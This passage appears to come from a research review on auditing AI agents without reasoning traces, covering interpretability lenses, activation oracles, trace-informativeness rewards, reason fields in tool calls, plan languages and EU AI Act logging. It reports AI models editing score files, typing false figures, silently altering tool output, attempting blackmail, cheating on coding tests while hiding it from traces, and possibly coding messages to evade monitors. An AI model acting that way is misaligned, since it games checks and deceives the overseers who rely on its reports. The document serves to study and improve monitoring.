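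Some failures occurred because the method could not match equivalent forms, such as "30" and a solution that wrote 30% as 30/100, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their rates as a lower bound. But both models learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden steps resemble those solutions. A model that developed its latent reasoning through reinforcement learning might use steps unlike those in any written solution.

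### Words the model has not written

A different method works on ordinary models and doesn't require the auditor to know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers because the model represents things differently there. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state h at position t would affect the final hidden state at that position or a later one, t′. They averaged this over positions and a thousand texts:

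$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

J<sub>ℓ</sub> translates the hidden state into the form the last layer uses, norm rescales it, and W turns the result into a score for every token. The auditor reads the highest-scoring tokens.

These words can show intermediate steps that the model uses to reach its answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time. Unlike a probe alone, these swaps provide evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

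One of the researchers' examples closely resembles the delivery case. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" while the model wrote the sentence in which it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false figures. In another test, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value. The lens showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call, where a log would contain only the call.

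The lens can also show whether a model is treating a scenario as a test, and how much that affects its behavior. In a scenario that gives an email assistant an incentive to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the patterns for such words.

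A list of words is much less informative than a trace, however. If "fake" appeared while the agent was editing the delivery test, it might refer to the edit or to the agent's suspicion that the whole task was an exercise. The lens covers only single-token concepts, though *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also chose their safety examples individually, so the examples don't show how often the lens would miss misconduct or raise false alarms.

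Some behaviour doesn't depend on these patterns. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing them almost eliminated multi-step reasoning, but the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour could also occur without showing up in the lens.

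Models may find it harder to control what the lens shows than what they write in their traces. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a named thing while copying a sentence, it copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden word reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial. Nobody had trained the model to evade the lens, so this advantage might not survive such training.

### Translating hidden states into sentences

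The newest methods train one language model to describe another's hidden states in full sentences. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an activation oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It receives that model's hidden states and a question in ordinary language, such as "Does the model believe this is a test?", and writes an answer.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers for its training. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the version developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which consists of two language models. One turns a hidden state h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone:

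$$h \;\to\; z \;\to\; \hat{h}$$

The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the better the description scores. The researchers found the descriptions readable and informative on three Claude models. But they also made verifiably false claims about the text the model had read, and further training didn't make these errors rarer.

A description can let the second model rebuild a hidden state even if a person can't learn from it what the state means. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better than the descriptions for classifying the same hidden states.

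Fine-tuning can leave oracles with blind spots, so they omit concepts that are present in the hidden state. They also tend to answer even when their confidence is low, which a reader can't detect from a plain sentence. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds a second stage of training that favours accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones, to reduce false statements.

Methods that describe hidden states in words come closest, of the ways to read those states, to restoring what the trace contained, because they can produce a statement such as "the model expects someone to count the passes". But as with a trace, an auditor still has to check whether the text matches what happened in the model. For now, it seems safer to use such descriptions to decide where to look, and then test them with a probe or a swap.

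All these methods need access to hidden states, which the customers of a commercial model don't have.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

If a model still writes traces, a developer can train it to make them more informative. The obvious method is to show each trace to a monitor and reward the model when the monitor correctly judges the model's behaviour. Earlier attempts brought only limited gains, according to Anwar and colleagues. Penalising a model when a monitor flags it can also teach the model to misbehave in ways that monitor doesn't detect.

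They use no monitor in training. Their reward comes from mutual information, which here means how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For a prompt x, the model produces n traces, z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub>, each with an output o. The reward for attempt i compares how likely its output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all n traces:

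$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Here π is the model's probability and |o<sub>i</sub>| is the length of the output. Suppose the delivery agent makes four attempts, and in one it writes "Changing the test is quicker" and edits the test. If that edit has a probability of 0.8 after this trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275, and the part in brackets is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the agent had written only "Let me sort this out", the edit might have been equally likely after all four traces, in which case the reward would be zero.

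A model could exploit this reward by developing a private code in which "Let me sort this out" meant it would edit the test. To discourage this, the researchers limit how much the model may change the outputs that follow from a given trace. They also treat all sufficiently informative traces alike, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

They tested the method on models whose traces other training had damaged. One, a 7-billion-parameter model, had learned to cheat on programming tests and keep this out of its trace:

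| Version | Cheated (%) | Solved the task properly (%) | Cheating the monitor caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| After, without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| After, with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating in the last version. Results were better for a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them, up from 39.5%.

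In a third model, training for shorter traces had removed some of the reasoning a reader would need. On difficult science questions, monitorability had fallen by a fairly small amount, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The method recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings.

Ordinary models improved too. On HarmBench, the two monitors' scores rose from 60.5% to 70.2% and from 63.8% to 74.6%, and the probe's rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. The evidence is weaker that the new traces did more to produce the answers. On a set of ethical questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, while the traces nearly doubled in length.

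*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) objects that the reward can favour information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for. A trace that drafted the agent's final message word for word would make that message easy to predict, but might not mention the edited test. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had themselves shown, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

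This matters for tool use because the reward favours traces that predict the model's actions, and the log already records those actions. A prediction is useful beforehand if a monitor can stop a harmful call. But an auditor reviewing the work afterwards wants to know why the model acted, and a trace can correctly predict an edit without giving the real reason for it.

### Paying for longer traces

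A company can also replace a large model with a smaller one that writes more and is therefore easier to monitor. OpenAI gave the same kind of reinforcement learning to a family of models whose pretraining budgets differed by up to a factor of 100, and found that the smaller models were easier to monitor at equal ability.

OpenAI calls the downside of this choice a "monitorability tax". Part of it is extra computation. As a rough illustration, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 20,000. Measured by parameters times tokens, the small model uses twice as much computation. It also has to make 20 times as many passes in sequence, so the user may wait longer. OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison.

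Using a smaller model that writes more also sacrifices some ability. A company with extra computing power could get slightly better answers by letting the large model think for longer instead. OpenAI describes the sacrifice as small, but it trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and programming. Switching to a smaller model also doesn't work for tasks that no smaller model can do, however much it writes.

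When this works, it restores more of the missing information than any other substitute, because the reader gets an actual trace. The extra text could still be a justification written after the fact, so a developer would want to check that the smaller model needs it. A developer could instead question a model only about suspicious runs, which takes less compute. OpenAI's follow-up questions helped monitors most when the model had reasoned only briefly, and repeating them helped further.

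### A reason in every tool call

Many developers can't see the trace or choose how a model was trained, but they do design the tools. They can therefore add a compulsory field to each call in which the agent states its reason. In the delivery case, the fourth call might then read:

```json
{
  "tool": "edit_file",
  "reason": "The test used the wrong limit for free delivery.",
  "file": "test_delivery.py",
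  "old": "50.00",
  "new": "50.01"
}
```

An honest agent would give this reason for its actions, but so would one that wanted to pass the tests quickly and avoid questions. If both are equally likely to give it, reading it doesn't change the odds that the agent cheated. An agent that writes for an overseer is also unlikely to give itself away. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since agents' replies to follow-up questions helped monitors less than the reasoning behind those replies.

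A model writes its call from left to right, so a reason can influence the edit only if its field comes first. Otherwise, it can only justify an edit the model has already written. Even a reason that comes first might have no effect. A developer who controls the model's output could test this by replacing the reason with a different one, such as "The code should include orders of exactly £50", and letting the model complete the call. If the model still edited the test, the original reason probably had little to do with the decision.

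Reason fields are more useful as claims to check than as evidence of the agent's motive. In the example, the agent says the test was wrong, and the developer can compare that with the shop's policy. If the agent wrote that it had already checked the checkout page, the developer could look in the log to see whether it had opened that page. Such checks can expose a false excuse, but even a true statement may not be the agent's motive.

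### Plans that show what each step received

A plan language divides the work into steps and records what goes into and comes out of each one. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, call theirs semi-formal because the structure follows strict rules while the instructions can be in ordinary language. A simplified plan for the delivery case might contain this step:

```text
<- verdict
    <= decide whether the code or the test is wrong
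    <- delivery policy
    <- code
    <- failing test
```

It reads from the bottom up. The model uses the policy, the code and the failing test to reach a verdict. The system passes the model only those three inputs, stores the verdict and numbers the step so that an auditor can find it later. NormCode also separates steps that call a language model from those that only select or rearrange data, which ordinary software runs the same way every time.

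This shows what information the model had when it made a decision, which even a good trace can leave unclear. If a later step receives only the verdict, an auditor knows that the verdict influenced it and that the raw files did not. But the plan doesn't record how the model reached the verdict from its three inputs. Dividing the step that produced the verdict would record more of that reasoning, though some judgement always remains inside a step.

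The isolation also means that if nobody lists the checkout page as an input, the agent can't notice that changing the code might break that page. *NormCode* reports perfect accuracy on adding numbers in different bases and a successful run of the language's own compiler. Those tests show that the system can carry out a plan, but they don't measure whether auditors find more misconduct with it.

### What European law requires systems to record

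The EU AI Act's duty to keep records is narrower than the "decision traceability" that *NormCode* says the Act requires. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to let the organisation that uses it oversee its operation.

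The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can get a loan. An agent that repairs an online shop's delivery code would not normally count. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first covers the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit, and the second covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

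Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but doesn't mention reasoning. Its most detailed requirements are for systems that identify people remotely. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require companies to keep logs for at least six months. A tool log with timestamps would probably satisfy much of these requirements.

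Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons. It gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could do that by citing an applicant's income and debts, without keeping a reasoning trace or knowing whether the model had relied on something else.
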